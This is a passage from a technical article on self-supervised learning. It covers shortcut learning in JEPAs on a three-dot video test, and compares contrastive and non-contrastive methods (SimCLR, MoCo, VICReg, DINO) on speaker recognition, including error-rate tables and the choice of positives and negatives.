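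| Predicting the movement between frames | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstructing the frames | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPAs located the still dot far better than the other dots. The InfoNCE version may have encoded roughly where the moving dots started, since its error for the unpredictable dot is close to that of the model trained on the true positions. Its error for the controlled dot is the same, which suggests that it made little use of the listed movements. Training a model to predict the movement from two consecutive frames reversed the problem, because the still dot is irrelevant to that task.

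*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) traces this kind of training back to slow feature analysis, a 2002 method whose goal was to find slow features, or representations that change little between frames. Sobal and colleagues worry that favouring such features could lead a self-driving car's model to learn cloud patterns instead of how other drivers behave, but their experiments used only small artificial videos.

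Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argues that a JEPA can represent a feature that is hard to predict if it helps predict other features. For example, a traffic light's changes are hard to foresee, but its colour helps predict whether the traffic will stop. In controlled experiments, unpredictable features became better represented when they helped predict other features. JEPAs may therefore represent useful moving objects, but they can still take the shortcut of encoding a fixed background, which is perfectly predictable. In the three-dot test, the JEPAs did poorly even on the controlled dot, whose movements they were given.

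### Both families on one task

In speaker recognition, the model should learn the voice, but it can use the microphone and room as a shortcut. Positives are normally two segments of the same recording, so they share all three. Augmentation adds noise and echo to make the recording conditions less useful as a shortcut. Lepage and Dehak tested how much this helps, and then used labels to take positives from different recordings of the same person. The table shows equal error rates with a small encoder.

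| Method | Same recording, no augmentation | Same recording, augmented | Different recordings, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 23.11% | 9.05% | 3.66% |
| MoCo | 20.27% | 8.49% | 3.73% |
| VICReg | 30.02% | 11.33% | 6.63% |
| DINO | 28.91% | 6.04% | 4.71% |

Every method improved when the positives came from different recordings, so VICReg and DINO had the same problem as the contrastive methods. SimCLR and MoCo gained the most and overtook DINO. Alkhalefi and colleagues also found that SimCLR gained more than VICReg from pairing different photos of the same class.

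The first column also gives reason to doubt that methods without negatives depend less on augmentation. In speaker recognition, VICReg and DINO had the highest errors without augmentation. Grill and colleagues do report that BYOL loses much less accuracy than SimCLR when random cropping is the only augmentation. This seems plausible because SimCLR can reject negatives just by matching colours, whereas BYOL's student can still improve by predicting whatever else the teacher represents. But the speaker recognition test didn't include BYOL, so BYOL's advantage may not extend to other methods without negatives.

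DINO's lead with ordinary positives isn't good evidence for dropping negatives either. With the training setup used for the other methods, its error was 19.24%. The error fell to 6.04% only after several changes, including a different optimiser, more varied augmentation and more detailed input. DINO also compares six segments of each recording instead of two, and takes about six times as much computation as SimCLR. Other methods without negatives did worse than SimCLR, with errors of 13.22% for Barlow Twins and 13.99% for BYOL. SimSiam collapsed despite its stop-gradient, and its error was 28.94%.

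Better positives don't always require labels. A method called SSPS searches the learned representations for recordings that probably come from the same speaker under different conditions. Lepage and Dehak report that, with a larger encoder, SSPS lowered the error from 6.41% to 2.57% for SimCLR, which uses negatives, and from 2.82% to 2.53% for DINO, which doesn't. With the better positives, whether the method used negatives made almost no difference to the error.

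### What can replace a well-chosen negative?

Training without negatives avoids strongly pushing away individual false negatives, but it also rules out conditional sampling of negatives as a way to fix shortcuts. BYOL and SimSiam can't use conditional sampling because their losses only compare the two members of a positive pair.

VICReg and Barlow Twins offer a partial substitute for negative pairs, because their penalties depend on which samples are in the batch. If a VICReg batch contained only frames from one video, an encoder that represented only the fixed background would receive a large penalty because its output wouldn't vary across the batch. Such batches could also hurt performance, as training only within a trajectory did in the maze experiments.

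Sobal and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, a constraint that stops the representation from staying constant over time, but they didn't test it. They also suggest using differences between frames as input, though this would remove useful backgrounds along with irrelevant ones.

Methods without negative pairs are less able to replace a negative that differs from the positive in one detail, such as a caption with two words swapped. A variance penalty only requires representations to vary enough across the batch, and captions about other things can supply that variation even if the original and swapped captions have identical representations.
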